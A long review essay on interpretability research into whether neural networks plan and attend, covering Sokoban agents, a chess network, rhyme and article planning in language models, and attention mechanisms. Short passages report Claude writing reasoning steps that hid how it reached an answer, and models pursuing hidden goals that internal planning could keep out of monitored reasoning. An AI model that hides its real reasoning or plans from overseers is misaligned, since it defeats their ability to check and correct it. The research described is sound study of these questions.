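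They then tried to change the agent's next action by altering the values of particular channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for box-movement channels, 53.2% for agent-movement channels and 88.1% for both together. It worked in about 99% of cases for the channels that represent the immediate next move, but this is weak evidence of planning because any agent must represent its next move somewhere. The rate for agent-movement channels is lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

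The paper is most informative about how the plans arise. The channels are connected by kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a square's new value depends on the old values around it. Some kernels start a path next to each box and each target, and others extend these paths. If "box right" is high at one square, a forward kernel raises it at the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. A backward kernel extends a path in the opposite direction, starting from the target. These weights encode where a push moves a box, so training has given the network part of a model of the game. The kernels that let a path turn are weaker, so a path continues straight where it can.

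Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, erasing its last few squares so that an alternative can grow. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went upwards at a junction, turned right and ran into a wall. The path then faded back towards the junction, where another branch grew and led to the solution. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the path did not fade, and the plan ran through the wall.

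They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned step had lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because short-term channels for different directions also use negative values to suppress one another at the same square, so that only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally faded within a step or two, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions.

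A good account of a mechanism should also suggest how to repair its failures. The agent was trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they reached their ends. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the paths by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. With larger factors, it sometimes got stuck on a wrong path.

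Most of this work concerns a single trained network. The researchers also examined four others, trained from different random starting points, and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most had the pattern of mutual suppression. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (an F1 score of 73.7%), so this replication is rougher than the original analysis. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. It is less clear whether networks of other designs solve Sokoban in the same way.

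### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

Researchers have strong evidence that the agent forms plans, because they can read its routes from single channels and identify the weights that extend those routes. They also have causal evidence that the plans influence its moves, from experiments that add probe weights, wipe channels and change channel values. Evaluation is the condition most open to doubt. Bush and colleagues support it largely with pictures of plans improving, but a plan could improve without the agent comparing outcomes.

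In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a comparison between plans. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. Using a probe, they could not find a value attached to each plan. The thinking time a level required also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

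The later discovery of pruning and mutual suppression showed that routes do compete inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and set its starting state so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network settled on the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it settled on the shorter. The network tends to keep the route that connects first or most strongly, and does not seem to compare the lengths of complete routes. In normal play, the route it keeps is usually the shortest, because paths grow one square at a time.

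This resembles the ring example, where the agent turned towards whichever side activity reached first. The Sokoban network does more, since it stores a direction for each square of the route and keeps or erases the route according to whether pushing the box along it would reach a target or run into a wall. In this narrow sense the network evaluates its plans by their predicted consequences, and the test with altered negative values shows that the evaluation has an effect. The more impressive cases, in which a plan changes because a push would trap the agent or cut it off from another box, have not yet been explained in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

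They describe what the network has learned as a "planning-like algorithm". That term is safer for readers who take planning to mean comparing complete futures and choosing the best. Its drawback is that it would have been a fair description of the agent's behaviour in 2019, before anyone had looked inside. By Bush and colleagues' definition, it is reasonable to say that the agent plans, as long as one adds that its known method of evaluation is crude.

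### Look-ahead in chess

Chess engines usually plan by running a search program that examines many possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero combines such a program with a neural network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each of the board's 64 squares as a language model processes a word. It chooses each move in a single pass through its layers and plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

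Many chess positions require no look-ahead, even from a person, so the researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which the player moves first, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about that third move should affect its choice of the first.

They tested this with interchange interventions, taking values from a slightly altered board on which a different move was best. In one of the later layers, replacing the values at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any square not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration to the board averaged only 0.55.

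They also found an attention head that often passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

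This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But the study followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines. They therefore use the term "look-ahead" and reserve "search" for networks that compare lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network favored two lines about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the lines compete partly on how strong their later moves are. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. However, the parts of the network involved varied with the pattern of the moves and with whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concludes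 that the results cannot settle whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many tactical patterns, each several moves long, might also represent later moves in a way that affects its choice of the first.

Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the state of the same network after each layer and fed it directly to the part that chooses a move. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the full network played a different one. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, and in nearly half of them the winning line ended in checkmate.

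Sandmann and colleagues found signs of look-ahead even in these puzzles, where an intermediate layer had the winning move but the network did not play it. They repeated the tests from the earlier study and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The last stage of processing, however, favoured safer moves. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers altered the state in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

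The network's look-ahead had found these wins, although its moves alone would suggest that it had missed them. Disrupting the look-ahead made the winning move even less likely, so it still had some influence on the final choice, but a preference for safe play had more.

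## Do language models plan what they are going to write?

Language models write one token at a time, and their basic training, predicting the next token of existing text, does not explicitly require planning. Yet a model can write a couplet whose second line makes sense and ends in a rhyme. It might choose each word as it goes and find a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it might choose the last word early and write a line that leads up to it.

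The finished couplet doesn't show which of these happened. If the model chose the last word early, its internal states must represent that word before it writes the words that lead to it. Since a transformer can use what its lower layers computed for earlier tokens, a word represented at the end of the first line would remain available throughout the second.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a word in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

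Most units in a language model are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's units outside its attention heads. It has 30 million artificial units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The researchers labelled features by the texts that activate them and traced which features increased the activity of others on a given prompt. This tracing describes the substitute, so it gives only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested that hypothesis by changing the corresponding values in the real model.

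The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at other tokens did not affect the last word.

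The words in between changed as well. The "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison, and the hunger was instead described as "a powerful habit".

The researchers then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote about a green meadow or a lone white rabbit. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

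The injection experiments show that the model can write towards a word the researchers supply. The suppression experiments are more informative because they show the model using a candidate of its own, but the detailed results cover only a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned a word that the features didn't capture. The results therefore establish that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

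### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a definition of planning that researchers can test on other models. Under this definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

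The second condition excludes some cases that look like planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the word in between is "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital. This is not planning under the definition, because the representation has done nothing to prepare for "Austin".

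Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The right article depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. Claude 4 Sonnet, another language model, generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand, rewriting them where necessary. About three-quarters of the final 458 need "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

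In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they increased the activity of other features that favour "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen the right article. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had chosen the wrong one, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the planning features had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

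The "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely mostly through other features, rather than directly because the two words go together. When the researchers froze all the other features, leaving only the direct influence, the effects became much weaker. This is what one would expect if the model first identifies the noun and then selects an article to fit.

The smaller models failed even though they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar task, a model had to complete a sentence about animals that leave until only one remains. Even the smallest models gave the right number when the experimenters supplied the verb, but when weak models had to choose the verb themselves, they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it did not influence the verb before it. On the article task, the two smallest models seldom had any planning features active. The middle-sized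 models had far fewer active when they failed than when they succeeded, and boosting those features corrected many of their mistakes. The middle-sized models seem to have learned the connection from noun to article without reliably activating the noun before choosing the article.

This is planning on a very small scale, since the planned word comes straight after the word it influences. The planning also does not carry over to every similar task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they got "la" right at most 60% of the time, and changing the few planning features the researchers found had little effect.

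### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets, where a model would have to plan much further ahead. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly by the method that Anthropic's team had originally expected. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

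When the researchers changed the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from the lines the models wrote after this change. With the features still changed, the models were no more likely to end these lines with the new rhyme than to end their original lines with it. The models did not seem to have written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme.

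Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the internal states at the end of many lines of each kind and added

v = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

to the state at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

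To test the second condition, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model finish what remained. For instance, they checked whether it would still write "trick" after "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now indicated that there was a rhyme to complete. When the second line had been written under the influence of v, the models produced the new rhyme about as reliably.

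The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide any effect of the line's own words. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the line, so their method seems the better test of whether those words help the model produce the rhyme.

But a model can prepare for a rhyme without having chosen the last word. If it retains only that the first line ended in "-ick", it could favour, at each step, words that often appeared in lines with that rhyme in its training text. The line would then tend to lead to "trick" or "thick", even if the model represented neither word until the end. This is a weaker ability than choosing "rabbit" and writing towards it, but Maar and colleagues count the influence of a retained rhyme sound as planning, which helps explain why they find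 planning even in models with 1 billion parameters.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where models store the information that determines the rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the internal state at one token from the second run into the first. The table shows how often the model then switched to the second rhyme, in per cent.

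| Model | State copied at the rhyming word | State copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next token. Only Gemma-3-27B used that information, while the other models relied on the rhyming word in the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads.

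Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and because they counted only the final rhyme, their experiment does not test whether the earlier words lead up to it. Still, their results are consistent with those of Maar and colleagues, who could strongly influence the rhyme from the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore have been unusual among models of its time in choosing a word as early as the line break.

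### Breadcrumbs and storage for later

A language model may compute information that helps it predict later words without computing it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) contrasted two explanations for such information in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* On the "breadcrumbs" account, a model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful again later. On the "pre-caching" account, the model also computes information that doesn't help predict the next token because it will help predict later ones.

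Ordinary training can produce pre-caching. Let L_j be the model's error in predicting what follows token j, and let θ_i be its weights as used at token i. The training signal for θ_i is

∂L_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂L_j/∂θ_i

The first term rewards computations that help predict the next token, and the sum rewards those that help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the sum and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but training doesn't reward it for preparing for later ones.

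The first experiment used a task in which preparing ahead should help. A small network receives a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but occasionally it must add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is difficult for a two-layer network, but it can compute one as each number arrives and store the result. The normally trained network did this. When the sum was required 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answers 0. It also learned to store the sines when the sum was required only 1% of the time, although about 90% of the stored values would never be needed.

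The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A version of GPT-2, a small early language model, reached a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, equivalent to choosing among about 27 and 30 equally likely tokens. A version given only the current token scored 5.33, or about 206 tokens. The myopic model therefore got 94% of the benefit of earlier text without preparing for later text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the Pythia family, however, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

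In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another way that information can appear early. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation learned because it helps at some tokens will also run at tokens where it doesn't. They also found that myopic training did more harm in tiny models trained on children's stories, where it raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for grammar did about equally well on the myopic and ordinary models. Preparing for later tokens seems to matter for telling a story but not for simple syntax.

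Rofin and colleagues measured how much each feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model affected later predictions compared with the immediate one. The features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less than others to forecasts of the next few words. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that future words can be read from internal states because of breadcrumbs rather than planning.

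That may be right for ordinary text, but breadcrumbs and planning are not really opposites. The stored sines are a clear case of pre-caching, yet they represent no future action and nobody would call them a plan. When a model represents "accountant" in order to choose "an", the representation helps with the very next token, so even myopic training could reward it. Backward planning always works this way, using a future word to choose the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break are a likelier case of pre-caching, since they probably do little for the first word of the line. Whether those features now shape the line is a separate question from how training produced them.

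### How far ahead, and how many possibilities?

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict a model's later tokens from its present state. On ordinary text, the probes did no better at a distance of eight tokens than a guess based on word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports similar limits when models write out their reasoning. Prediction accuracy fell over the next eight tokens, especially on questions that depend on knowledge and understanding. It held up for longer only on tasks with a regular structure, such as working out parity. Regular text is a poor test of planning, though. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task needs no plan.

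According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), experimenters in this line of work have usually fixed in advance how many tokens ahead to look for a plan. That could hide the kind of plan found in verse, where a rhyme belongs at the end of a line, however many tokens away that is. A probe fixed at eight tokens ahead, for example, averages over many places where there is nothing to plan.

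How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's processing of the prompt shares with its internal states at later tokens. The shared information fell quickly for strings generated by a formal grammar, but stayed high or rose when models had to find a path. The states also carried information about alternative correct paths, which suggests that a model can keep more than one possibility open.

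Such measurements can show that a later word is predictable even when the model hasn't planned it. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the state at the end of the prompt. The probes did fairly well on some models. They then replaced that state with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually kept its original choice. A typical sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

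In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and the model used "habit" when "rabbit" was unavailable, so it held two possible endings. To weigh them, it would also need some measure of how good each was and would have to choose on that basis. To evaluate their consequences, it would need to represent something about the line that each would require. None of these experiments has shown that it does either. The evidence fits a simpler process, in which both words become active because they rhyme and suit the topic, and the model uses the more strongly active one.

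Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes, and the largest Qwen-3 model plans some of its articles, by the definition that Hanna and Ameisen use. Neither result meets the stricter definition from the Sokoban research, which also requires an agent to evaluate its plans. The Sokoban agent at least abandons routes that run into walls, and nobody has found a comparable step in a language model's choice of rhyme. The language models studied are all small or older, though, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improved with size, so larger models may do considerably more planning.

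### Plans written out in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often includes a plan. Maar and colleagues call such a plan explicit, and one that exists only in internal states implicit. An explicit plan requires less of the network, because the model can reread a written outline at every later token and does not need to hold all of it internally. An experimenter can also edit the outline and see whether the answer changes, without knowing anything about the model's units.

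But the written steps are not always the ones that produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. In another example, Anthropic asked Claude to compute the cosine of a large number and gave it a hint about the answer. Internally, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, and it wrote intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer but looked like an ordinary calculation.

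Whether models plan internally matters for safety because researchers have caught models pursuing hidden goals by reading the models' written reasoning. A model that could plan at length in its internal states would not need to write such a plan down. Hanna and Ameisen observed little such complex planning in the Qwen-3 models, but recommend monitoring for it as models grow.

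## What internal activity would show that a network attends?

A transformer's attention heads perform a particular calculation. A network can perform it without attending in the psychological sense, and a network without attention heads may attend in that sense by other means.

### The component called attention

An attention head combines information from different positions, such as the words of a sentence. For each position i, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, set out the rest of the calculation in two steps:

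a_i = softmax((q_i · k_1, ..., q_i · k_N) / √d_k)

f_i = a_i1 v_1 + ... + a_iN v_N

Here N is the number of positions and d_k is the length of a query. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so f_i is a weighted average of the values. With two positions and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the result consists mostly of the first value.

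The formula does not require the weights to depend on a task. If all the scores are equal, each of the N positions gets the weight 1/N, and the head averages what it receives. Another head might always give nearly all its weight to the preceding word. That head selects, but its selection, like that of the cells of the retina, does not change when the goal changes.

Bramlage and Cortese built such heads into an agent that played seven Atari games. The agent received a list of features, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, and the experimenters added up to 128 irrelevant ones. The version with several heads learned slowly, but it coped better with many irrelevant features than two comparison networks without heads. Ignoring those features may explain some of this advantage, but part of it seems to have come from combining distant inputs, which is useful whether or not a network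 ignores anything. When the experimenters placed the relevant features next to one another, the comparison network that combines neighbouring inputs improved, while the agent with heads did about as well as before.

The weights sometimes changed with what was happening in the game. In Breakout, when the ball came close to the paddle, one head put much more weight on the positions of the ball and the player and much less on everything else. This is what we would expect of attention, as long as the features with large weights were also the ones that influenced the agent's moves.

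### Do attention weights explain outputs?

The weight a head gives a word can differ from that word's influence on the result. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a word whose value is 0, and 0.1 to a word whose value is 10. The result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the word with the small weight. If two words have the same value, weight can move from one to the other without changing the result.

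Researchers argued over this in 2019, mostly about recurrent networks that used a layer of attention to classify texts. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights with other measures of how much each word mattered and found only weak agreement. They could also often find very different weights for the same text that left the network's prediction almost unchanged.

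In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to produce unusual weights, and found that a simpler model did worse with these weights than with the ordinary ones. They also found tasks on which a network did just as well when all the weights were equal, so the weights could explain little about how it did those tasks.

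Researchers never fully settled the dispute, but it became much less important as they turned to interventions. They now often treat a large attention weight as a clue to where a head gets its information, then change or remove what the head passes on, as Jenner and colleagues did in the chess network.

### One word for many processes

Psychologists also disagree about the function itself. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue that the word names no single process or brain system. Psychologists use it both for the fact that people respond to some things and not to others, and for the process that is supposed to explain that fact. Saying that a driver missed a road sign because she wasn't attending to it therefore explains very little. Hommel and colleagues think selectivity arose as a by-product of how animals evolved to control their movements with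 many senses at once. They would stop using "attention" as the name of a system and study the various processes that produce selectivity.

In a related view, the neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis treats attention as an effect of selection, whereas earlier theories treated it as the cause (Guarino 2018, *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*). Even *Attention as a Unitary Concept*, which defends the ordinary concept, concludes that only about half of the current meanings of "attention" have to do with selection.

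Hommel and colleagues rightly criticize explanations that stop at the word "attention". Their criticism applies less to a claim that specifies which information a network selects and by what steps. For such a claim to hold, a cue should first set a priority that the network represents in its internal state. That priority should then change how the network processes later input, so that the selected content gains influence over later steps and the output, and the rest loses it.

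To test this, an experimenter can present the same input after different cues, so that any difference in processing must come from the cue. Copying the internal priority from one run into another should make the network select what the other cue indicated. If the input has two parts, x and z, the experimenter can measure the influence of x by changing it to x′ and leaving z alone:

influence of x = |y(x′, z) − y(x, z)|

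Here y is the network's output. The influence of x should be large when the cue favours x and small when it favours z.

### Selection in recurrent networks and monkeys

Shibata and Sugisaka (2004), in *Dynamics of a recurrent neural network acquired through learning a context-based attention task*, trained a network that had no built-in attention mechanism. The network received two images in turn, and the first determined which area of the second it had to classify. According to Shibata's later summary, the network learned the task from a signal that indicated only whether its final answer was right.

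To succeed, the network must have kept some information about the first image and used it on the second. But we cannot tell from its answers where in its processing the selection took place. It could have suppressed the irrelevant area as soon as the second image arrived, or recognised both areas and used only one to determine its answer.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and their colleagues investigated this question in monkeys and in a trained network. The monkeys watched a field of moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. When a monkey was judging motion, information about colour still reached the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, at a strength similar to that of a relevant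 signal. This suggests that the monkeys' brains did not block irrelevant information early. However, the irrelevant signal did not accumulate towards a choice.

Mante and colleagues found the same pattern in a recurrent network trained on a version of the task, and used fixed-point analysis to find out how it worked. For each context, the network had a line of fixed points, and the position of the network's state along that line recorded the evidence so far. Both motion and colour pushed the state away from the line. The state then returned to a new position on the line if the evidence was relevant, and to one close to its old position if it was not.

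Three numbers are enough to imitate this behaviour: c for the accumulated choice, m for the motion signal and k for the colour signal. In the motion context, they follow these rules:

c(t+1) = c(t) + 0.5 × m(t)

m(t+1) = 0.5 × m(t) + motion input

k(t+1) = 0.5 × k(t) + colour input

One unit of motion input raises m to 1, after which m falls to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Meanwhile c rises by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1, and stays there. One unit of colour input has the same effect on k, but c does not change. In the colour context, k replaces m in the first rule. A probe could read the colour equally well in both contexts, so it would miss the selection. To detect it, the experimenter has to check whether k changes c.

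It is less clear that monkeys select in this way. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simplified models to the prefrontal recordings and found that two mechanisms fitted equally well. In one, the context changes the recurrent dynamics, as in the three rules above, and in the other, it slightly changes the inputs before they arrive. Both would produce selective behaviour. Researchers can investigate an artificial network further because they can read its connections and hold its inputs fixed.

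Sometimes a network also has to maintain a priority after the cue is gone. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained a recurrent network that had to remember a rule for a few seconds before using it in a decision. An experimenter could look for the priority in such a network during the delay, when neither the cue nor the evidence is present.

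### Covert attention in convolutional networks

People can attend to a place without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In the classic test, devised by Michael Posner, a cue marks the place where a faint target will probably appear, and people detect the target better there than elsewhere. Many theories explain this as the brain moving a limited resource, or a kind of spotlight, to the marked place.

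Sudhanshu Srivastava, William Wang and Miguel Eckstein tested whether a network needs an attention mechanism to benefit from a cue. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks* (2024), they trained networks that process images through layers of small filters, with no attention mechanism or feedback connections. The networks were trained only to detect targets accurately, yet the cue helped them much as it helps human observers. Making the networks smaller did not change this benefit, though one would expect it to if the benefit came from a limited resource.

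The benefit can arise from sensible use of evidence. Suppose a target is present half the time, at one of two places, and the cue marks the right place in 80% of those cases. Let L_1 be the evidence at the marked place and L_2 the evidence at the other, where each L is the probability of what the observer receives there if the target is at that place, divided by its probability if it is not. An ideal observer reports a target when

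0.8 × L_1 + 0.2 × L_2 > 1

If L_1 is 3 and L_2 is 0.2, the total is 2.44, and the observer reports a target. If the values are swapped, the total is 0.76, and the observer reports no target. The observer processes both places equally well but gives more weight to the first. This weighting meets the last condition for attention, even though the observer has no spotlight and no shortage of resources.

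In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, the same three researchers examined the units inside such networks. Units in early layers responded to the target or the cue at a particular place. In later layers, more units responded to both, and the cue had a stronger influence on their response to the target. Some units added up evidence from the two places. Others were opponent units, excited by a target at one place and inhibited by a target at the other. The cue also reduced the activity of some units.

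This progression fits the expected order, with separate signals first and a combined judgement later. A stronger test would be to silence the units that combine cue and target, then check whether the cue stops helping while the network can still detect targets.

### A global workspace in a language model

In these cases the task defines what the network should select. A language model does many tasks with the same internal states, so its selection would have to be more flexible. Global workspace theory, an influential account of how the brain makes information available for conscious use, offers one idea of how this could work. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can read it, and attention affects which information enters.

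In July 2026, Anthropic reported evidence of a similar arrangement in its Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) first looked for information that a model could put into words if asked. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Let h_ℓ,t be this list at layer ℓ for token t. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the list would change the final layer's lists for that token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

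J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The resulting tool is called the Jacobian lens. It multiplies a residual stream by J_ℓ, then applies the model's normal final step for choosing a token, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model produce it, now or later. Averaging over many texts is essential because it picks out what the model is generally ready to produce, rather than just what one context leads it to produce next.

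The "J-space" consists of the states you can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. All the directions together cover most of the residual stream, so the J-space is defined by how few are active at once and is not a separate compartment. In the middle layers, about 25 are typically active beyond chance, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

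### What gets into the J-space

The best evidence of selection comes from an experiment on counting characters. A model has to track line length to continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in length. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 11 such passages with different instructions. Numbers were almost absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text. They appeared when it had to state the length of a line, and were even more common when it had to give the first letter of the number for that length.

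For one passage, the model answered "46" when asked about length and "F" when asked about the first letter. The researchers then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answers became "65" and "S", but the model still broke its lines in the same place.

The text is the same in each condition and the instruction acts as the cue, so this is close to the test for attention described above. The instruction changes what enters the J-space, and the contents of the J-space then determine the answer. Information outside the J-space still has some influence, since the model uses the line length to decide where to break a line even when the line length stays outside, but entering the J-space makes information available for other uses.

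Some contents of the J-space have no effect on the task at hand. Given a passage in Spanish, the model had "Spanish" in its J-space about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, the colour signal in Mante's network was present but had no effect when the task was to judge motion.

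Gurnee and colleagues also told the model what to think about while it copied an unrelated sentence. When the topic was citrus fruit, "orange" was the top-scoring word in several layers. A topic appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the topic wasn't mentioned at all. The model's control is therefore imperfect, and some of the effect may not be control, because just mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

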